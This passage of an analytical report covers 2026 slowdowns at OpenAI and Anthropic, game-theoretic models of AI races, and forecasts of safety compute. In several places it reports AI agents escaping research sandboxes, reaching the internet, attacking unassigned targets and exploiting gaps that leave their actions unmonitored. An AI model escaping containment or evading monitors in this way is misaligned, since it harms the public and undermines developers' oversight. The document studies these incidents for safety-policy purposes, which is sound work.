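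OpenAI used the time to isolate risky workloads more strictly and extend its monitoring. It had previously monitored mainly the work it considered most dangerous, leaving some training and other runs with tools unmonitored. It now requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, and for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, so an agent could keep working for an hour after detection.

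OpenAI moved safety and alignment research into the new secure environments first, so a pause in capability research did not have to delay safety research for as long. It also increased the compute for studying how its models reason, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

These measures did not prevent another escape. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and resumed training on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that during the pause the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source components and mistakes in the setup of OpenAI's own services that they could use to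 leave their closed environments, move between systems and reach the internet.

OpenAI fixed the flaws and said its tests had revealed no easy way for agents to get online unnoticed, which does not rule out harder ways. The search also helped other companies. One flaw, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, let attackers run their own code on affected systems. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February but had not released a new version, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

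OpenAI therefore used the 11 days to make real repairs, but there is little outside evidence that they were sufficient. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified the patches.

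OpenAI also restricted releases. In September it first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations, then widened access over several days, but kept the model's most advanced cyber capabilities from the general public. This gave some security teams a head start of a few days, though software repairs take weeks or months. Later that month, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) stated that OpenAI had dropped plans to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving it spared customers that risk, but the risk to OpenAI's own systems depends on how its staff use the model.

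### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest delay of the year was to its Mythos model. It held the model back from general release from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches. During part of that time, selected organisations used Mythos to find flaws in important software. The delay gave defenders a head start, although most of the flaws they found were still unfixed months later.

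In August Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and halted cyber evaluations by outsiders, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. This can slow deployment more directly than a training pause, because product engineers build the features that attract new use.

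When Anthropic postponed its next model by at least six weeks, it moved more than 100 employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to safety and security, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and inference is running finished models. Moving these employees slows capability research while adding to safety work, so the effect may outlast the six weeks.

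*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's announcement, in which he wrote that the main purpose was to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Nobody can yet judge the result, because the new training run had not begun by early December.

Outsiders may also find it hard to confirm that the delay happened. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough. But the newsletter also notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors in its October 26 filing. It infers that the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

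| Slowdown | Length | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June | Use by selected organisations |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for upcoming models | Two weeks by August 18 | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | 11 days to October 1 | Security testing by agents |
| Anthropic postpones pretraining | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Sales of current models, and safety work |

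Anthropic also kept releasing new models between the pauses, with Opus 5.5 on September 22 and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. According to Tech Trenches, it has held some newer models back from general release until its misuse classifiers improve. This is closer to slowing deployment than the widely reported delay was.

### A waiting period and outside evaluators

Anthropic has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model during the wait for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work are exempt. If Anthropic trained such a model every six months, the wait would take up about 8 percent of the time between models, but it would slow research by less than that because staff could keep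 using the previous model.

The exemption again requires separating safety research from capability research, which is difficult. Anthropic itself decides which projects count as safety research, and a team that wanted to use the new model immediately would have a reason to call its project safety work.

Outside evaluators working inside an AI company could check its decisions about when to slow deployment. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving such evaluators continuing, employee-like access to its offices, systems and internal risk assessments. He compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside banks. The evaluators could publish their findings, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security.

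Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have not given them the full access they promised. Developers have trade secrets to protect, which makes open access expensive and inconvenient. The review by METR and Redwood shows that evaluators can find serious faults even with limited access. To confirm that a pause can end, however, they would also need to test the repairs before training resumes.

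### Why a developer may not slow down alone

A developer that pauses loses ground to rivals that keep going. OpenAI said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and complained that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards. Amodei considers six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead.

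In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this problem as a race between AI developers. Each developer has a level of skill and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Care slows a developer down, so the one with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is the probability that its AI avoids disaster. A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a developer minds losing.

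Suppose two developers know each other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses care s, the other can overtake it by choosing care just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, while losing to the careful leader is worth (1 − e)s. The follower accepts second place only if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore chooses a level of care equal to its lead divided by enmity (Δ/e), up to a maximum of 1, so it is more careful when its lead is larger and less careful when enmity is greater. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, it chooses care of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If its lead shrinks to 0.15, its care falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent.

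Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy resembles this result. The revision dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A developer following that rule is most likely to continue development when its competitors are closest.

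Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also find that danger can grow when more developers compete, and when they know more about each other's abilities. The second finding suggests that OpenAI may be adding to the danger by publishing its perplexity over time, which it has begun doing to give the industry a shared measure of progress. But the developers in their model can't make agreements, and OpenAI wants to use the measure as the basis for an agreement.

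In a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which Gan calls the closest to his own, firms or a planner decide once how to divide resources between speed and safety. This is a reasonable way to study how competition affects safety budgets, but it can't represent a firm that pauses after an incident, repairs its systems and resumes, as OpenAI did twice in 2026.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that making a catastrophe worse doesn't deter competitors if it would harm them all equally. In a simplified version of the argument, winning is worth V, losing is worth nothing, and a catastrophe that costs each competitor D has probability q whoever goes first. Deploying first is worth V − qD and waiting is worth −qD, so deploying first is better by V, however large D is. Competitors may therefore deploy even when they expect a net loss, in conditions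 that Tan calls the "suicide region".

That result holds only if waiting doesn't affect the risk. If a careful developer's delay lowers the probability of catastrophe from q to r, waiting gains (q − r)D, so the size of the catastrophe matters again. Amodei's case for slowing down depends on this possibility. Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, but several developers are now earning billions of dollars at the same time.

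Tan discusses a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. The players in that study choose before the race begins, whereas those in Tan's model are already racing. Tan suggests making a developer liable for 2D, the combined loss of both competitors, or requiring the winner to share the prize. Liability would have to deter developers in advance, since nobody could collect damages after an extinction.

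Tan predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the AI race. Events in 2026 partly contradict him, because OpenAI stopped some training after a break-in that did little economic damage. But the company resumed the training within weeks, and in August its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of "an incredible feeling of urgency" to prepare for similar developments elsewhere.

### Slowing everyone at once

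If competition puts a developer that pauses alone at a disadvantage, a rule that binds every developer should help. Siddiqui reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. Agreement may be difficult, partly because rivals who agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel under competition law. Amodei wants governments to allow limited exceptions for safety.

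The employees who signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* want government support for an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The AI Futures Project uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. It thinks domestic regulation may be a good place to start.

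*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a possible American law based on five principles, two of which would slow developers directly. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes one as a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, meant to stop a model from building its own successor without human involvement. The other would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that exceed certain capability thresholds but lack matching safeguards. The remaining three principles are risk assessments that also cover internal use, independent tests and audits, and embedded evaluators.

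Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the July break-in showed that a group of agents could attack targets nobody had given them. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to reveal much about how to control stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, though the six-week delay adds about an eighth of a year.

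Amodei rejects a complete halt. He argues that AI has great benefits, that developers can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei does not explain why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would know if it can't. Mowshowitz also doubts that required tests would change much, since the major laboratories already test their models.

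Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Donald Trump oppose an imposed or industry-wide slowdown. Zuckerberg wants each company to decide for itself. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had held back one of its own models. Deciding individually lets a company with a faulty model wait without delaying another company whose safeguards are ready. But it works badly when the danger falls mostly on people outside the company, who have no say in the decision.

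Opponents can also argue that slowing deployment would help China catch up. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If developers produced two new generations of models a year and lost the full 90 days each time, they would lose about six months a year, the low end of that range. The real loss would be smaller because other research would continue, and Amodei wants to preserve the lead by restricting exports to China. Still, a unilateral American slowdown can use up the lead only once, so it needs a clear purpose, and to last for years it would probably need an agreement with China.

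So far the United States has a voluntary arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. Amodei writes that it advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord sets no amount of money or compute for safety, so a company could honour it while its safety spending fell further behind the use of its AI.

### Learning from use

Some harms come to light only when people use a system, so slowing deployment can also slow learning. Economists disagree about how fast adoption should be. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that adoption should be gradual when society learns about a technology's risks over time. Gans (2025) finds that faster adoption is generally better when society learns from adoption itself. In that case, society learns little by waiting, and customers lose the benefits of better models in the meantime.

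The argument for faster adoption works well for harms that people can repair. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new kind of AI is dangerous. If it is, each month of full use has a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. After 12 months without one, the chance that the AI is dangerous has fallen to

0.1 × 0.8¹² / (0.1 × 0.8¹² + 0.9) ≈ 0.8 percent.

Society has run a 9.3 percent chance of disaster to learn this. If a disaster would wipe out six months' worth of AI's benefits, the expected loss is about half a month, compared with the nearly 12 months of benefits gained from the year of use. But if a disaster would permanently end 50 years of benefits, the expected loss is about 56 months, and people would learn that the AI was dangerous too late to use the knowledge.

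Waiting is worthwhile only if it reduces the danger enough to justify the delay. If the danger stays the same, society faces the same gamble a year later and has lost a year of benefits. In the example, the whole risk is equivalent to losing about 60 months of expected benefits, so a year's delay is worthwhile only if it removes at least a fifth of the risk. Successful safety research during a pause could do that, but waiting alone could not.

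Deploying an AI at a smaller scale makes each month safer but slows the collection of evidence about its risks. If the chance of disaster is proportional to use, running the AI at 1 percent of full scale would take 100 years to produce as much evidence as one year at full scale. Small releases help when a failure at that scale is recoverable, or when minor failures give warning of major ones. Suppose a dangerous system causes 20 near misses for every disaster, so that a near miss comes first 20 times out of 21. If everyone stopped for good at the first near miss, a 10 percent chance of disaster would fall to about 0.5 percent.

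The July break-in was a near miss of this kind, and both OpenAI and Anthropic changed their practices in the following months. But OpenAI's models escaped again in September, and the company has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Developers learned from these warnings, but they decided for themselves when to resume training. The low figure of 0.5 percent depends on people recognising the first warning and stopping until they have removed its cause.

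## Putting the figures together in a forecast

Anthropic has published more of the figures needed for a forecast than any other frontier developer. This forecast covers the year from the third quarter of 2026, when the company measured the share of its research compute that went to safety. It estimates how large that share would need to be at the end of the year to keep safety compute per unit of use the same as at the start.

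The calculation is

s₁ = s₀ × g_D / g_K,

where s₀ is the safety share now, g_D is the factor by which use grows in the year, and g_K is the factor by which research compute grows. It rests on five assumptions:

- Safety research starts with 6 percent of research compute, as in Anthropic's sample week in July.
- Research compute grows fourfold, as the company's total compute bill did between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026.
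- A dollar buys the same amount of compute throughout the year.
- Safety compute protects people as soon as the company uses it.
- Today's ratio of safety compute to use is the target, though nobody has shown that it is high enough.

### The share needed after one year

| Measure of use | Growth in use | Calculation | Safety share needed | Safety compute per unit of use if the share stays at 6% |
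|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, at its first-half pace | 14-fold | 6% × 14/4 | 21% | 29% of today's |
| Anthropic's revenue, at 45% a quarter | 4.4-fold | 6% × 4.4/4 | 6.6% | 91% of today's |
| Weekly users, at ChatGPT's pace | 1.5-fold | 6% × 1.5/4 | 2.25% | 267% of today's |

The middle row uses the growth rate that Mowshowitz took from preliminary third-quarter results. The final figure was about 47 percent, which raises annual growth to 4.6-fold and the required share to 7 percent. The last row uses OpenAI's user growth because Anthropic hasn't published a comparable series.

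All three rows start from the same 6 percent and the same growth in compute, so their results differ only because of the choice of indicator. A critic using first-half revenue could argue that Anthropic must more than triple its safety share, while someone counting users could argue that the company could cut the share by more than half and still keep up.

Which row applies depends on the risk. For the risk that agents will take unauthorised actions, the relevant measure of use is agent activity. If agent activity doubles every three to five and a half months, it grows 4.5- to 16-fold in a year, and the share needed is 7 to 24 percent.

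Even in the first row, the main obstacle would be moving another 15 percent of research compute to safety within a year, rather than paying for it. Safety research used close to $400 million of compute in the third quarter of 2026. Fourteen times that is about $5.5 billion a quarter, compared with $1.6 billion if safety's share of research compute stayed at 6 percent. But quarterly revenue would by then be about $237 billion, so safety research would take just over 2 percent of it.

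A second year of 14-fold growth would raise the share needed to 73.5 percent (21% × 14/4). The share would pass 100 percent after about 27 months, and from then on even a company that did only safety research could not hold the ratio steady.

### If compute grows faster or slower

Anthropic's latest accounts show compute spending growing faster than the forecast assumes. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* reports that compute and infrastructure expenses rose 382 percent in the year to the third quarter, to 4.8 times their earlier level. Some of the increase came from expensive short-term contracts, so capacity grew less than spending.

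Anthropic's signed contracts suggest slower growth. According to Sacra, $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Fourfold growth from the third quarter's $9.86 billion would cost about $101 billion over the same four quarters. The committed spending alone would be enough for about 2.4-fold growth, if nearly all of it goes to compute. Anthropic expects to buy more and can do so at short notice.

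| Growth in research compute | Share needed if use grows 14-fold | If use grows 4.4-fold | If use grows 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 35% | 11% | 3.8% |
| 4-fold | 21% | 6.6% | 2.25% |
| 4.8-fold | 17% | 5.5% | 1.9% |

Compute spending can also grow faster than revenue. According to Sacra's figures, Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute expense in the second quarter of 2026 and $1.72 in the third. Revenue rose by 47 percent between those quarters, so compute spending rose by about 78 percent. A budget set at a constant share of compute spending would have grown faster than revenue that quarter, after growing more slowly for more than a year.

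Fourfold growth is harder to assume for a second year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. They can grow faster than the world's supply while they can still take compute from others. After that, their growth depends on chip production. If Anthropic's research compute only doubled in the second year while use grew 4.4-fold again, the safety share would have to rise from 6.6 to about 15 percent.

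### Counting researchers instead of compute

The same exercise is less reassuring for headcount. Anthropic's headcount grew about 2.7-fold in the year to September 2026, according to Financial Express. If it grows at the same rate again, it will go from 5,300 to about 14,300. Anthropic hasn't said how many of its employees do safety research, so the table uses an assumed share of 6 percent, or about 320 of the 5,300, to match the compute share.

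| Growth in use | Safety researchers needed | Additional researchers | Share of all staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-fold | about 4,450 | about 4,130 | 31% |
| 4.4-fold | about 1,400 | about 1,080 | 9.8% |
| 1.5-fold | about 480 | about 160 | 3.3% |

The shares in the last two rows look achievable, but the headcounts do not. Safety organisations worldwide add about 130 technical staff a year, so even the slowest growth in use would require one company to hire more people than the whole field gains. Anthropic could also move its own engineers to this work, but they would need a year or more to gain experience.

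If the company's safety team grew only as fast as the field, by 21 percent a year, it would have 81 percent as many researchers per unit of use after 1.5-fold growth, 28 percent after 4.4-fold growth and 9 percent after 14-fold growth. User growth, which left a large surplus of safety compute in the first table, leaves a shortage of researchers here.

Automation could close much of the gap for a year. In the earlier example, where AI speeds up four fifths of the work tenfold, each researcher gets through about 3.6 times as much. With 21 percent more researchers, the team does 4.3 times as much work, nearly matching the 4.4-fold growth in use. In a second such year, the team would grow by another 21 percent and use by another 4.4-fold, so the work done per unit of use would fall to about 27 percent of its starting level.

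Reviewing suspicious agent activity needs far fewer people than research does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that a second monitoring system, which examines agents' work afterwards, flags one or two transcripts in every thousand. About 50 high-priority cases a week go to human reviewers. If each case took an hour, 18 people could handle fourteen times as many, or 700 a week. The work would need many more people if the automated stages missed a lot of dangerous activity and people had to search for it themselves.

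### Adding a 12-month delay

So far the forecast has assumed that safety compute protects people immediately. If protection takes 12 months to arrive, the protection available in the third quarter of 2027 depends on what Anthropic spends now. To match use at that point, the company has to multiply today's safety compute by the whole year's growth in use, and find the extra in today's research compute:

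- for 14-fold growth, 6% × 14 = 84 percent of research compute now;
- for 4.4-fold growth, 6% × 4.4 = 26 percent;
- for 1.5-fold growth, 6% × 1.5 = 9 percent.

With the delay, 6 percent is too little by every measure of use in the forecast.

A constant delay lowers protection as a share of use, but that share does not keep falling each year. If safety compute and use both grow 4.4-fold a year, a one-year delay keeps protection at the level needed for the previous year's use, which is 23 percent of current use. Shortening the delay to six months would raise that to 48 percent without additional spending. Running monitoring on existing chips would avoid most of the delay.

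### How past forecasts fared

Forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too low. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. One unlikely event doesn't discredit a forecaster, but both groups also gave low odds to the scores that models later achieved on other tests.

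Developers have underestimated their own growth too. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $900B Valuation Bid Makes More Sense Now* reports that in summer 2025 Anthropic was telling investors not to expect a profit before 2028. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, though it returned to a loss in the third.

The same article gives a revenue projection of $10.9 billion for that second quarter. Actual revenue was $11.56 billion, about 6 percent higher. The projection also put computing costs at 56 percent of revenue. The accounts show about 48 percent, though the two figures may not count the same costs. A forecast for the current quarter can therefore be fairly accurate even when one for two or three years ahead is badly wrong.

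The safety workforce also grew faster than expected. A 2022 model predicted 484 technical staff for 2025, but a later count found 620, 28 percent more. Part of the difference may come from organisations that the earlier count missed. This error is still much smaller than the gap between 4.4-fold and 14-fold revenue growth, so forecasts of use need much wider ranges than forecasts of staff.

For example, suppose a forecaster is 80 percent sure that Anthropic's revenue will grow between 2- and 14-fold in the year, and 80 percent sure that its research compute will grow between 2.4- and 5-fold. If the two are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the middle estimate of the safety share needed is

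6% × √(2 × 14) / √(2.4 × 5) ≈ 9 percent.

The 80 percent range runs from about 3 to 26 percent. The chance that 6 percent would be enough is about 30 percent.

Revenue and compute tend to rise together, because higher sales pay for more chips and a shortage of chips limits sales. This correlation narrows the range and makes it somewhat less likely that 6 percent is enough. But the forecaster's two starting ranges are judgements, and people who have underestimated AI growth before have reason to raise the upper end.

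### Turning the question into scored forecasts

A forecast needs a threshold, a date and a source that will settle it. Without these, a question like "Will safety spending keep up?" can't be scored, because two people could look at the same accounts and disagree about the answer.

| Question | Source | Date | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Anthropic's revenue outgrow its compute spending? | Its quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission for July to September 2027 | December 31, 2027 | Revenue above $1.72 per dollar of compute and infrastructure expense |
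| Will Anthropic give safety a larger share of its research compute? | Its latest published measurement of compute allocation | June 30, 2027 | At least 10% of AI research compute |
| Will repairs to open-source software catch up with the flaws Anthropic reports? | Its public dashboard | June 30, 2027 | Fixes for at least 25% of flaws reported to maintainers |

The $1.72 threshold is the ratio for the third quarter of 2026. If the ratio rises, a constant share of compute will have grown more slowly than revenue. The forecaster above would give a rise about a 70 percent chance, provided research's share of all compute stays steady.

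A threshold just above 6 percent for the safety share would be too easy to reach. If AI-run research, with its 12 percent safety share, grew from a quarter of research compute to half, the overall share would rise from 6 to 8 percent even if the safety share within each kind of research stayed the same. Anthropic also expects its figures to shift if developers agree to slow down together, since less capability research would raise the safety share. A second question about the amount of safety compute would distinguish these cases, if the company published that amount.

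According to the dashboard, maintainers had fixed 629 (12 percent) of the 5,087 reported flaws by November 2, 2026. At about 100 fixes a month, they will have fixed roughly 1,430 by the end of June. That would be 28 percent of all reported flaws if Anthropic reports no more, but 16 percent if it reports another 500 a month. The answer will probably be no unless fixes speed up or new reports become rare.

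Forecasters should decide in advance what to do if a source stops publishing. Anthropic has said it will publish its compute measurements regularly, but no law requires it to. The simplest rule is to cancel the question if Anthropic publishes nothing new by June 30. Another option is to ask separately whether it will publish, because a failure to publish would also be informative.

A common way to score the answers is the Brier score,

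(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70 percent forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower is better. Somebody who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. One result reveals little about a forecaster's skill, so the average over many questions matters more.

Forecasters could pose more questions if several developers made comparable disclosures. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log the chip-hours, model and purpose of each workload and publish totals. They estimate that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6 percent of all compute, auditors could confirm a large shift in resources but couldn't reliably tell a safety share of 6 percent from one of 3 percent.

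### Common mistakes

Forecasters often mistakenly extend an exceptional period of growth. Mint reports that Anthropic's revenue rose 1,089 percent in 2025, before the 14-fold rise in the first half of 2026. But two more years at the 14-fold pace would take quarterly revenue from $17 billion to about $3.3 trillion. Annualized, that is more than two fifths of American GDP. A forecaster can rule out this projection in a minute by comparing it with a total it can't plausibly approach, such as GDP.

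Extending a single quarter's growth is worse, because the result depends heavily on which quarter is used. The 144 percent growth that Nolan reports for the second quarter of 2026 would produce a 35-fold rise if repeated for four quarters, while the third quarter's 47 percent would produce a 4.6-fold rise. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* says that demand for Claude Code and the company's other products may be approaching saturation, which could slow growth further, but that exponential growth may also continue.

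People also compare pledges with run rates, which can make safety's share of a company's income look much larger than it is. The OpenAI Foundation planned to spend $1 billion in its first year, across all its areas, which is 2.5 percent of OpenAI's $40 billion run rate in August 2026. The Foundation's $25 billion commitment equals more than 60 percent of that run rate.

The same error can make a forecast of deployment too high. Anthropic's $895.4 billion in commitments is more than 50 times its third-quarter revenue, but about half isn't due until 2031 or later, and some contracts run to 2045. A forecaster who treated the whole sum as next year's compute would predict more than twenty times the growth the company could pay for.

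The mistake of treating spending as protection is harder to detect because the accounts can still be correct. Spending totals would have included the cost of Anthropic's biological weapons filters even during the 11 months when the filters were off on its contractors' platforms. The dashboard question avoids this mistake by counting repaired flaws instead of the money spent finding them.
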